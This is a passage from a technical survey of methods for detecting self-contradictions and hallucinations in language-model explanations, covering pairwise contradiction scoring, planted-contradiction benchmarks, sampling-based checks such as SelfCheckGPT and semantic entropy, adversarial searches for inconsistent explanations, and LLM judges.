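Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, one of which looks for steps that contradict each other. An entailment classifier estimates *C(i, j)*, the probability that step *i* contradicts step *j*, for every pair of steps. The score is:

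Self-consistency = 1 − max of C(i, j), over all pairs with j < i

A text therefore gets the score of its worst pair. Suppose the classifier gives the survey explanation contradiction scores of 0.02 for sentences 1 and 2, 0.96 for sentences 1 and 3, and 0.03 for sentences 2 and 3. Self-consistency is then 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, and a reviewer knows which two sentences to read. The mean would be nearly useless because in a text of ten sentences, one pair at 0.96 would raise it by only about 0.02.

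Judging a text by the highest contradiction score among its sentence pairs can cause many false alarms because there are so many pairs. A text with *n* sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten sentences make 45. If the classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, and these errors are independent, the detector will wrongly flag about 36% of ten-sentence texts that contain no contradiction (1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.36). Checking the same ten sentences against a source, with the same error rate per sentence, would wrongly flag only about 10%.

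| Sentences | Pairs | Clean texts flagged at 1% per pair | Clean texts flagged at 0.1% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 4% |
| 20 | 190 | 85% | 17% |
| 35 | 595 | Over 99% | 45% |

To keep false alarms on ten-sentence texts down to 5%, the classifier could wrongly flag only one pair in nearly 900. This calculation again makes the simplifying assumption that errors are independent. Each sentence belongs to nine pairs, so one awkward sentence may cause several false alarms in the same text, and the real share of flagged texts is probably somewhat lower than 36%.

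Splitting sentences into atomic facts creates more pairs to compare, and a biography with 35 facts has 595 pairs. But without splitting, the detector cannot find a contradiction inside a single sentence, such as "This is based on military spending, not military spending" in the fact-checking data of Feher and colleagues.

Golovneva and colleagues compared ROSCOE's scores with the judgments of five expert annotators on reasoning written by GPT-3 and similar models. ROSCOE scores both self-consistency and contradictions between the reasoning and the source. On five datasets, the better of these two scores separated faulty from sound reasoning with an AUROC of roughly 0.67 to 0.79. (The paper reports Somers' D, a rank correlation that equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when the label is yes or no.) These results are for whichever kind of error the scores tracked best, so the figures for contradictions alone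 may be lower. A threshold was also hard to choose, because for ROSCOE's scores in general, one that separated good from bad reasoning in one dataset could flag almost everything in another.

False alarms matter most when contradictions are rare. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to catch chatbots contradicting themselves in *I like fish, especially dolphins*. Their pairwise detector compared each new line only with the same speaker's earlier lines, which skipped most of the possible pairs, and used the highest contradiction probability as the line's score. In natural conversations, 381 of 8,933 lines were contradictions. The detector caught 74% of them, but only 24% of the lines it flagged were contradictions, so about 900 were false alarms.

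Long texts also have too many pairs to test one by one, and most pairs are unrelated. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions among the 1,755 clauses of a local government's staff policies, which make over 1.5 million pairs. They first paired each clause with the 25 that seemed most relevant. Similar wording alone was a poor guide, because a contradicting clause shares the topic but asserts the opposite. They therefore had a language model write an imaginary clause contradicting each real one, and also searched for clauses similar to the imaginary one. This left about 31,000 pairs, which a small model cut to 490, including 92 of the 100 contradictions the researchers had planted. A stronger model then judged each remaining pair separately. A single explanation hardly needs such a search, because running a classifier on 45 pairs takes little compute and false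 alarms are the bigger worry.

### Reading the whole text at once

A model that reads the whole text makes one decision instead of 45 and has context that an isolated pair lacks. Nie and colleagues tested whether this helps by training the same classifier both ways. Reading the whole conversation was more accurate on dialogues like those in the training data (97% against 93% for pairs) but less accurate on conversations between people and chatbots (70% against 85%).

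A further test suggests why. The researchers took dialogues whose last line contradicted an earlier one and deleted the earlier lines involved, which removed the contradiction. The classifier that read the whole dialogue correctly labelled only 34% of these edited dialogues as free of contradiction, compared with 78% for the pairwise classifier. It had apparently learned what a contradicting last line tends to look like and gave too little weight to what the line contradicted.

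The same weakness could inflate other results. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on examples and raised its accuracy at detecting contradictory dialogues from 64% to 97%. But ChatGPT had written the contradictory dialogues, while those without contradictions came from two older public collections. A model could therefore have scored well by recognising ChatGPT's style.

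Large language models can find self-contradictions without special training, but the wording of the request strongly affects their performance. Sami and colleagues gave two models, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick, one policy document at a time and asked for every self-contradiction. The models found over 90% of the planted contradictions, but less than 14% of what they reported was correct, presumably because asking for "all" contradictions encourages long lists. When the models instead judged selected pairs in context, their F1 rose from between 0.20 and 0.23 to between 0.64 and 0.81.

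*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes a method between these two. A model is first prompted to extract a shorter list of 5 to 15 factual statements from a response, leaving out opinions, questions and obvious truths. A further prompt is used to find contradictions within that list, including conflicts of timing and cause. This filtering removes much of the text that could cause a false alarm, but because it leaves out opinions, the method can't detect when a writer praises a plan in one paragraph and condemns it in the next.

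### Contradictions planted in documents

A test of whole-text reading needs contradictions whose locations are known, and the easiest way to get them is to plant them. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *Understanding Self-Contradictions in Documents with Large Language Models*, did this for ContraDoc, a collection of news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages. GPT-4 picked statements from a consistent document and wrote a contradictory version of each. The researchers either inserted the new sentence or replaced the original with it, leaving it to conflict with something else in the text if it could. They discarded results that read unnaturally, and two annotators checked each remaining contradiction. ContraDoc contains 449 documents with one planted contradiction and 442 without any.

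GPT-4 did best of the four models tested, but its results depended on the task:

| Task given to GPT-4 | Share of contradictions found |
|---|---|
| Answer yes or no: does the document contradict itself? | 8% |
| Answer yes or no, and quote the evidence if yes | 39% answered "yes"; 36% also quoted the planted sentence |
| Knowing that there is one contradiction, name the five likeliest sentences | 70% (random choice: 16%) |
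| Given one of the conflicting sentences, find the other | 77% |

The model could often recognise a contradiction when told that one existed, but it rarely reported one otherwise. Its accuracy on the yes/no question of whether there was a contradiction was 54%, close to guessing. People also had trouble, correctly flagging and locating 27% of the contradictions in 150 documents, compared with 35% for GPT-4.

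GPT-4 found some kinds of contradiction much more often than others. When it had to name five sentences, it found 88% of the conflicts between numbers ("all the donors are between 20 and 45", but one of them is 70) and 85% of plain negations. It found 61% of conflicting opinions, 56% of contradictions of cause and effect, and only 50% of conflicting emotions, as when a rescue team searches for a boy "worriedly" and then "happily".

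GPT-4 found contradictions more often when the conflicting passages were further apart, the opposite of what Li and colleagues expected. It found 89% of the contradictions between passages more than four sentences apart, 63% of those between closer sentences, and 51% of those within one sentence. They suspect that the mix of contradiction types explains this, since the documents differed in how many conflicts of number or emotion they contained. A planted sentence can also conflict with several places in a document, which would make it easier to notice. Whatever the cause, the result is not reassuring for anyone checking short explanations, where the conflicting sentences are always close together.

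GPT-4 is out of date, and later models make different mistakes. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, which is also an older model, on the ContraDoc documents. It flagged 76% of the contradictory documents but also 40% of the clean ones. When the researchers had it review its own answer, it flagged 67% of the contradictory documents and 14% of the clean ones. With or without the review, it would be hard to use where contradictions are rare. If 5% of documents contained one, as in the data of Feher and colleagues, about 9% of the flags would be correct without the review and 20% with it. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests newer judges on ContraDoc documents and ROSCOE reasoning chains.

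Correctly flagging a document as contradictory is of limited use if the model quotes the wrong sentences. Among the contradictory documents that GPT-4o flagged without a review, its quotations included the planted sentence 70% of the time. Tan and colleagues raised this to 83% by deleting the quoted sentences, asking again, and repeating until the model found nothing more, but the model then quoted about six sentences per document instead of two. A final prompt to narrow the list reduced it to about two sentences, which included the planted one 76% of the time.

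Planted contradictions may not resemble the ones that writers produce by accident, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) provides some evidence on accidental ones, from published research papers on microbes and cancer. A human evaluator had identified 13 contradictions in the papers. Of the models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found any of these, and each found one. GPT-5 also found five real contradictions that the evaluator had missed. The models also reported contradictions that did not exist. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the figures for a subgroup did not add up, then showed in the same response that they did.

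### Reasoning that does not fit its answer

The term "self-contradictory" sometimes covers more than claims that conflict. Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, apply it to three types of faulty reasoning. They studied questions about pronouns that people find easy:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reasoning is correct but the answer is wrong | A guard is a fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The reasoning notes that the guard admires the writer's novels, and the answer is that "he" is the guard. |
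| 2 | The reasoning is wrong but the answer is correct | An analyst runs into an attendant who keeps raising "his" voice. The reasoning picks the attendant because "his" refers to a man. |
| 3 | Two steps contradict each other | A cleaner is angry with a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The reasoning states that the farmer brought the dirt, then concludes that "she" is the cleaner. |

Only Type 3 is a self-contradiction in the sense used so far. Identifying Types 1 and 2 requires knowing the right answer. No two statements in the Type 2 example conflict, and a reader who did not know whom "his" referred to could not classify it. Some Type 1 cases contain a conflict because the reasoning plainly leads to a different answer, but the definition does not require one. In most Type 1 cases, the reasoning stopped before it reached a conclusion.

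The researchers took questions from WinoBias, WinoGender and WinoGrande, and collected reasoning from GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus. In one test on 50 WinoGender questions, GPT-3.5 answered 86% correctly, yet 60% of its responses counted as self-contradictory under the broad definition. Many of these must have been Type 2, with a right answer after bad reasoning. Claude 3 Opus had self-contradiction rates between 2% and 12% when it gave the answer before the reasoning.

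Liu, Sanyal and colleagues then tested GPT-4 as a detector. With a yes/no question and six examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 25.3% on GPT-3.5's responses to WinoBias questions that go against social stereotypes. They raised this to 52.2% by asking about specific fallacies, such as assuming the conclusion, and combining GPT-4's replies with whether each answer was right. Four computer science students did the same task on 150 examples and averaged 66.7%.

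Only one of the 129 faulty responses in that test was Type 3, so the 52.2% is not a score for finding self-contradictions. GPT-4's F1 on Type 3 alone was 3% there and between 12% and 28% on four other sets of responses. These percentages are rough because some of the other sets also contained very few Type 3 cases, but they suggest that this GPT-4 detector was much worse at finding contradictions between steps than the 52.2% implies. The detector also needed an answer key to reach 52.2%.

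### Contradictions that no single pair reveals

Some contradictions depend on a further premise. "The plan received 52% of the vote" and "the plan passed" are compatible until a third sentence states that a plan needs two-thirds of the vote to pass. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) uses the term "conditional contradiction" for the equivalent problem with retrieved documents, where two documents conflict only because of what a third one states. A pairwise detector misses such cases because it compares only two sentences at a time. Testing every group of three is unattractive, since ten sentences contain 120 such groups and each could produce a false alarm. Having a model read the whole text is more promising, provided that it connects the sentences.

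The premise needed to show that two statements contradict each other is often missing from the text. In one conversation collected by Nie and colleagues, a chatbot introduced itself as a stay-at-home mom and soon afterwards said that it didn't have any kids yet. Recognising the conflict requires the premise that a mom has children. Any current language model can supply that premise, but an explanation about tax law or medicine may require a much more specialised one. The detector then needs the relevant knowledge, even though it doesn't need a source document.

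### Pairs that only look contradictory

Two sentences can seem incompatible when they describe different times or groups. "Support stood at 52%" and "support stood at 44%" do not conflict if the polls took place in March and June. Sami and colleagues define two rules as contradictory only if both apply to the same situation and no course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for faculty therefore cannot contradict a stricter one for temporary staff. But two rules that give different officials the final decision on the same request do conflict, even if they contain no opposing words.

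The information that settles such cases is often in the next sentence. For example, a general rule may seem to conflict with a clause elsewhere until one reads the exception that follows the rule. GPT-5.1 raised 29 false alarms when it judged pairs of government clauses in isolation, but only 5 when it also saw the five clauses before and after each one. The share of planted contradictions that it caught also fell, from 81% to 76%. When GPT-5.1 rejected a real contradiction, it had usually concluded that the two clauses applied to different situations.

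For a short explanation, a sensible compromise would be to use a pairwise classifier to flag pairs of statements that may contradict each other, then have a language model judge each flagged pair given the whole explanation. This should remove many false alarms, but it cannot recover a contradiction that the classifier missed.

Reported claims cause a similar problem, and they are common in fact-checks, which have to repeat the statement they reject. "The post says that three in four adults support the plan" is compatible with "only 52% support the plan", but without the words "the post says", the two sentences contradict each other. A detector that ignores those words will flag a good fact-check, while one that assumes them where they are missing will pass an explanation that calls a statement false and then repeats it as fact. Conflicting opinions attributed to the same person are harder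 still. If a doctor calls a project a breakthrough and later dismisses it, she may have changed her mind, or the text may misreport her views.

A model may contradict itself because it is correcting a mistake. Suppose it reasons that "52 plus 38 is 80, so a fifth took neither side", and continues with "that should be 90, so a tenth took neither side". The two results conflict, but the reader ends up with the right one. *AbductionBench* (2026) uses a prompt that counts a step as an unresolved contradiction only if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. An explicit correction counts as backtracking. A judge therefore has to see everything that comes after a step, because the correction may be several sentences away. A detector that sees only the two conflicting steps will flag the text even if the model resolves the conflict elsewhere.

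In other cases, a single extra fact would make two apparently contradictory statements compatible. "Cassie hates coffee" and "she buys coffee every day" seem to conflict, but not if her job is to fetch coffee for her colleagues. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, studied 275 debatable pairs like this. "Contradiction" was the most common label among 100 annotators for every pair, but never the unanimous one, and on average only 62% chose it. In one pair, the first statement is that the National Football League semifinals are set, and the second is that some people were unable to disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy annotators saw a contradiction, but both statements could be true if the organisers had fixed the dates and promised their sponsors not to announce them yet.

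The researchers asked 13 language models to invent facts that would reconcile the two statements in each pair. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, also acted as the judge and initially labelled 195 of the pairs as contradictions. An invented fact succeeded if the judge found that it did not contradict the first statement and that, together with the first statement, it entailed the second. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 63% of the pairs, while the smallest models succeeded on 11% to 16%.

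This is a demanding test, because two statements can be compatible without one following from the other. The best model still passed it for well over half of the pairs the judge had called contradictions. Those labels make sense under the looser definition of contradiction, but under the strict one a detector should not flag any pair that an added fact can genuinely reconcile. Chan and colleagues worked with pairs that had divided the annotators, so the result does not extend to clear contradictions.

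An explanation might include the claims that the council adopted a plan and that the old rules still apply. Both can be true if the plan doesn't take effect until January. If the explanation or its source gives that date, a detector should not flag the claims. If neither does, the reader cannot tell whether the model left out a fact or made a mistake, so flagging the claims is still useful as a way to request the missing date.

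## Comparing several outputs of the same model

Several methods look for made-up claims by querying a model more than once and comparing the outputs. In the survey explanation, "The survey covered twelve regions" conflicts with nothing else in the text, so a detector that reads only the explanation has no reason to flag it. But if the model made the number up, it may well write "nine regions" when given the same prompt again. Most of these methods need no source, so they also work when a model answers from what it learned in training.

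### Sampling the same answer many times

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that repeated answers should agree on facts the model has learned and differ on claims it makes up. Their method takes a main answer, generated at temperature 0 to suppress the randomness, and measures how well 20 samples generated at temperature 1 support each of its sentences.

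The researchers compared five ways of measuring support, and two worked best. One gives an entailment classifier each sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. If *C* and *E* are the classifier's probabilities for contradiction and entailment, then:

Score of a sentence = average of C / (C + E) over all samples

The other method uses a language model to judge, yes or no, whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. For "twelve regions", 14 "no" replies and 6 "yes" replies give a score of 0.7.

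Both versions have trouble with samples that never mention the point. A language model should answer "no" for such a sample, so a true detail that the model rarely includes looks invented. The classifier version ignores the neutral probability, so its score for such a sample is nearly arbitrary. If the classifier assigns 97% to neutral, 2% to contradiction and 1% to entailment, the sample still contributes 0.67.

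Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. Annotators had found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025), in *SelfCheckAgent*, later ran both versions on 998 solutions that GPT-4o, now an old model, had written to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Only 137 of the solutions were fully correct. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A detector that guesses at random gets a score equal to the proportion of items it should flag.

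| Method | False sentences, biographies | True sentences, biographies | Faulty solutions, mathematics | Correct solutions, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73% | 27% | 86% | 14% |
| Entailment classifier | 93% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Prompted language model | 93% | 67% | 96% | 57% |

On biographies, both versions beat a simpler method, which used the probabilities GPT-3 had given to its own words and scored at most 88% on false sentences. On mathematics, the classifier version did little better than guessing. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, point out that two solutions can share most of their steps but end in different numbers, and that two quite different-looking solutions can reach the same correct answer. They found that detectors of this kind generally had more trouble recognising correct solutions than faulty ones, so a user who relied on them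 would have to recheck a lot of sound reasoning.

Generating 20 samples takes a lot of computation, but the prompted version works almost as well with four. Its scores for whole biographies had a correlation with human judgments of 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. Sampling is therefore mainly useful when there is no trustworthy source to check claims against.

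*FactSelfCheck* (2025) describes a successor that compares individual facts instead of whole sentences. It stores each fact as a triple, such as (survey, covered, twelve regions).

### Grouping answers by meaning

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning, since differently worded answers can mean the same thing. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might name the variant KRAS G12C (correct) on one attempt and G12D (incorrect) on the next.

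The method samples ten answers to a question and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?", although the single word would entail nothing by itself. If *p(c)* is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over all groups

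This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The original version weights answers by the probability the model gave them, and performs about as well. Suppose someone asks a model ten times how many regions the survey covered:

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten say twelve, in various wordings | 0 |
| Nine say twelve, one says nine | 0.33 |
| Five say twelve, three say nine, two say ten | 1.03 |
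| Ten different numbers | 2.30 |

In the third row, the calculation is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03. The score is calculated for the question as a whole, so if the survey did cover twelve regions, the half of the answers that are right get the same 1.03 as the wrong ones. High entropy indicates that the answer depends on chance, which makes an error more likely but doesn't prove one.

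Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, reached 0.69. The models were open models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2.

The result depends on how the method groups the answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 twice gave the date 1 October 1998 and once gave only the year. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer. An ambiguous question can also cause a false alarm, because several different answers may be right.

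Explanations are longer than these answers, and resampling whole sentences works badly because a new sentence may be about something else, such as a person's work rather than their family. Farquhar and colleagues instead split the text into claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. For "the survey covered twelve regions", one question would be how many regions the survey covered. The original model answers each question three more times. The method computes the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averages over the questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

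### Writing a second sentence for the same place

An earlier method kept the model on the same subject by leaving it a blank to fill. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, used only two sentences at a time:

1. A small program extracts a triple from a sentence, such as (he, was born, August 15, 1955).
2. The model that wrote the text receives everything before that sentence, plus the triple with its last part missing, and writes a new sentence that fills the gap.
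3. A second model, or the same one in a new role, explains whether the two sentences contradict each other and then answers yes or no.

In one example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. When given a prompt with the birth date left blank, it wrote that he was born in 1960. Both sentences were wrong, because he was born in 1957.

The evaluation used encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 people, places and things. The method produced a contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the judge, detection had an F1 of 79% to 84%, depending on which model had written the text. With Vicuna as the judge, it found only a quarter of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text. All these models date from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

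Each contradiction counted in the 17.7% was between a sentence in ChatGPT's text and one that the model wrote only for the test, not between two sentences in the same text. A reader would normally see only the sentence in the text and would not notice the contradiction.

When a newly generated sentence contradicts one in the text, the new sentence may be the only false one. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so the original was false in at least that share. If the original was also false in half of the remaining cases, the total would be about 82%. A contradiction is therefore good evidence that the original sentence is false, but not proof.

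Comparing outputs is most useful where a search finds nothing. The annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or other online text. The method also found contradictions when the model worked from retrieved text. On short factual questions, the share of ChatGPT's answers that the method flagged fell from 18.2% to 12.7% with retrieval, and about 84% of those flags were correct. Many of the remaining contradictions arose because the retrieved text was irrelevant or did not contain the answer. The method's main drawback is the computation it requires, since detection used about 79 times as many tokens as writing the description.

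### Mistakes that every sample repeats

All these methods depend on wrong answers varying from one output to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, and Farquhar et al. and Mündler et al. both acknowledge that their methods miss such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models make self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or even slightly more.

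Semantic entropy worked well on errors that varied between samples, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for four models. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing and often worse. This follows almost from the definition, because entropy is zero when all the samples agree, and no correct answer can score lower than that. The finding about scale is more informative, because it implies that sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

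Results on newer models fit this pattern. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detection methods on seven datasets, using answers from GPT-5.4 and three other models. Depending on the dataset, for 39% to 99% of the questions the models got wrong, all the answers fell into one group, so the entropy was zero. On GPT-5.4's answers, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, far below the 0.79 reported in 2024.

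Part of this drop may come from how the researchers grouped the answers. They put answers together if their numerical representations were similar enough, rather than checking for entailment, so two long summaries that differ in a single figure could easily end up in the same group. A related score that uses the degree of similarity, without sorting the answers into groups, reached 0.75 on a set of financial summaries where standard semantic entropy scored 0.49. At least on that dataset, the samples differed in ways that the grouping hid.

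A model's probabilities for its own words can reveal some errors that the model repeats across samples. A score based on these probabilities reached 0.75 on reading-comprehension questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.48, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong. No method was best on every dataset. For GPT-5.4, the best method on each dataset scored between 0.67 and 0.81, and Pawar and colleagues warn that the top methods were too close together to rank with confidence.

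Comparing different models can also expose a repeated mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had repeated an error across its outputs. Tan, Sun and colleagues used this approach to improve a detector that reads the models' internal activations. But the percentage comes from a single pair of models, and two models that learned the same misconception would still agree.

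Long explanations are also harder to check because a model builds on what it has already written. Once the survey explanation contains the invented "twelve regions", a later sentence may well state that support was highest in three of the twelve. If a detector resamples that sentence with the earlier text in place, the samples will tend to repeat the number twelve. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found such an effect in four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the one that started the run. There were also far more of these later claims (10,900) than initial ones (2,858). Chakrabarti compared only false claims, so the result doesn't show how well the method separates them from true ones. It does suggest that each claim should be checked in a fresh prompt, without the earlier text.

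### Searching for an input that reverses the explanation

Changing the input can reveal inconsistencies that repeating it does not. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that answers questions about a picture. The model answers yes when asked whether there is an animal in the picture, "because there is a dog in the image", but answers no when asked whether there is a husky in the same picture, "because there is no dog in the image".

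The researchers searched for such pairs automatically. The model they tested had learned to read a premise and a hypothesis, explain how they were related, and then choose entailment, contradiction or neutral from the explanation alone. The search kept the premise fixed and looked for a new hypothesis:

1. Train a second model to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to the hypothesis that would have led to it.
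2. Take an explanation from the original model and write statements inconsistent with it. One rule deletes "not". Another changes the form of the sentence, so that "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" becomes "X implies Y".
3. Give each inconsistent statement to the backwards model, which proposes a hypothesis likely to produce it.
4. Give that hypothesis to the original model with the same premise.
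5. Record a success if the new explanation exactly matches one of the inconsistent statements.

One premise was about a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. Given the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and gave the explanation "snowboarding is done outside". The search then produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside", for which the model predicted contradiction and gave the explanation "snowboarding is not done outside".

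The search found 1,044 pairs of inconsistent explanations from 9,824 test examples, and 540 of the pairs were distinct. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "riding a helmet with a helmet". Applying the 82% rate to all 540 gives about 443 realistic, distinct pairs. The reported success rate is this figure divided by the number of test examples, or 4.51%.

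This percentage measures how often the search succeeds, not how often users would meet an inconsistency. Ordinary inputs are not chosen to produce inconsistencies, and the researchers' three manual attempts to find inconsistent pairs failed. But the search required an exact match, so it would have missed any contradiction worded differently, and the model probably had more inconsistencies than the search found.

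Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, made the search faster and more productive. They dropped the sentence templates, which someone has to write separately for each dataset, and used three general rules: add or remove a negation, replace an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replace the last noun with an unrelated one. The opposites and unrelated nouns came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They ran both searches on the same model, WT5-base:

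| | Original search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent statements tried | 24 million | 88,000 |
| Examples with at least one inconsistent pair | 2.19% | 12.88% |
| Time | 10 days | 40 minutes |

More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On a set of commonsense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations above those of CAGE, an older model (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1). Yet the search for contradictions succeeded on 0.95% of the questions for WT5-base and 0.42% for CAGE. Adding relevant facts from ConceptNet to the input slightly lowered WT5-base's 12.88%, to 11.45%. Jang and colleagues tested small models trained for one task, so these rates may not apply to current general-purpose models.

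If two explanations of the same picture contradict each other about the dog, at least one must be wrong about the picture. Camburu and colleagues point out that both may still accurately describe how the model reached its answers, because the model may have detected the dog when it processed one question and missed it when it processed the other. The fault would then lie in how it processed the picture. Alternatively, the model may have processed the picture correctly both times and produced a false explanation. The inconsistency alone does not show which of these happened, so further tests are needed.

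An inconsistent pair of explanations is not evidence against the explanation that started the search. For example, "Snowboarding is done outside" is true even when the model generates the opposite claim elsewhere. The search is therefore better suited to testing a model before release than to checking an individual explanation.

### Whether an explanation favours its own prediction

An explanation can also fail by supporting the opposite answer equally well. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) shows this with a hotel review that GPT-4 had to classify as truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 cited the review's very positive language whichever verdict it was asked to explain. That description may be accurate, but it gives no reason to prefer one verdict over the other.

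Their measure, prediction-explanation consistency (PEX), compares the model's confidence in its prediction with and without the explanation. If *a* is the prediction, *¬a* its opposite, *q* the question and *e* the explanation, then:

PEX = log [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)]

The first term is the log odds the model gives its prediction after receiving the explanation, and the second is the log odds without it. Suppose the model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the explanation raises this to 0.97, PEX is about 2.1 (using natural logarithms). Zhao and Daumé treat scores above 2 as consistent. If the probability instead falls to 0.6, PEX is about −1. "Truthful" is still the more likely answer, but the model's own explanation has made it less likely than before.

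Zhao and Daumé count negative scores as inconsistent. On hotel and product reviews, scores were negative for 62% of Yi-1.5's explanations, 75% of Llama 2's and 86% of Mistral 7B's. Rates this high cast some doubt on the measure itself. Zhao and Daumé had fine-tuned the models to classify reviews without explanations, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered the models' confidence whatever the explanation said. For hotel reviews, Mistral's average score was −5.6, which corresponds to the odds falling by a factor of about 270. Changing the wording of the prompt also changed the ranking of Mistral's explanations considerably, with a rank correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between two versions.

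A test on new reviews gives better evidence that differences in PEX are meaningful. The researchers first trained each model to prefer its explanations with higher PEX scores, which raised the average score by 1.8 to 6.6 points. They then trained a second model on a few of the first model's predictions and explanations, and tested how well it predicted the first model's verdicts on new reviews. The second model's F1 was up to 9.7 points higher when it learned from the high-scoring explanations. An explanation that helps predict a model's verdicts presumably reflects something about how the model decides, although this is an indirect test of faithfulness.

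PEX requires access to the model's output probabilities, and Zhao and Daumé tested it only on tasks with two possible verdicts. PEX also does not measure whether an explanation is true. For example, the explanation "The reviewer never stayed at the hotel" would strongly favour the verdict "deceptive", so it could get a high score even if nothing in the review supported it.

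## Asking a language model to judge the explanation

Several of the methods above use a language model to give a verdict on a pair of sentences or a whole text. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

### What the judge receives

A judge usually gets the source, the explanation, a definition of the error and an answer format. For the survey example, a short prompt could be:

> Source: A survey of 1,200 adults found that 52% supported the plan and 38% opposed it.
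>
> Statement under check: Three in four adults support the plan.
>
> Explanation: The statement is false, since only 52% supported the plan. The survey covered 1,200 adults across twelve regions. Most respondents opposed the plan.
>
> Does the explanation contain unsupported content? A claim is unsupported if it conflicts with the source, or if a typical reader could not infer it from the source. This applies even if the claim is true. Paraphrases and correct calculations count as supported.
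>
> Answer "yes" or "no". If "yes", quote each unsupported passage.

A correct reply would be "yes", with the quotations "across twelve regions" and "Most respondents opposed the plan". One could instead use the last line to request a probability, which lets the user set a threshold, or a bare label, which takes the least compute. To detect self-contradictions, one would change the definition and leave out the source, so the judge can't mistake a conflict with the source for a conflict within the text.

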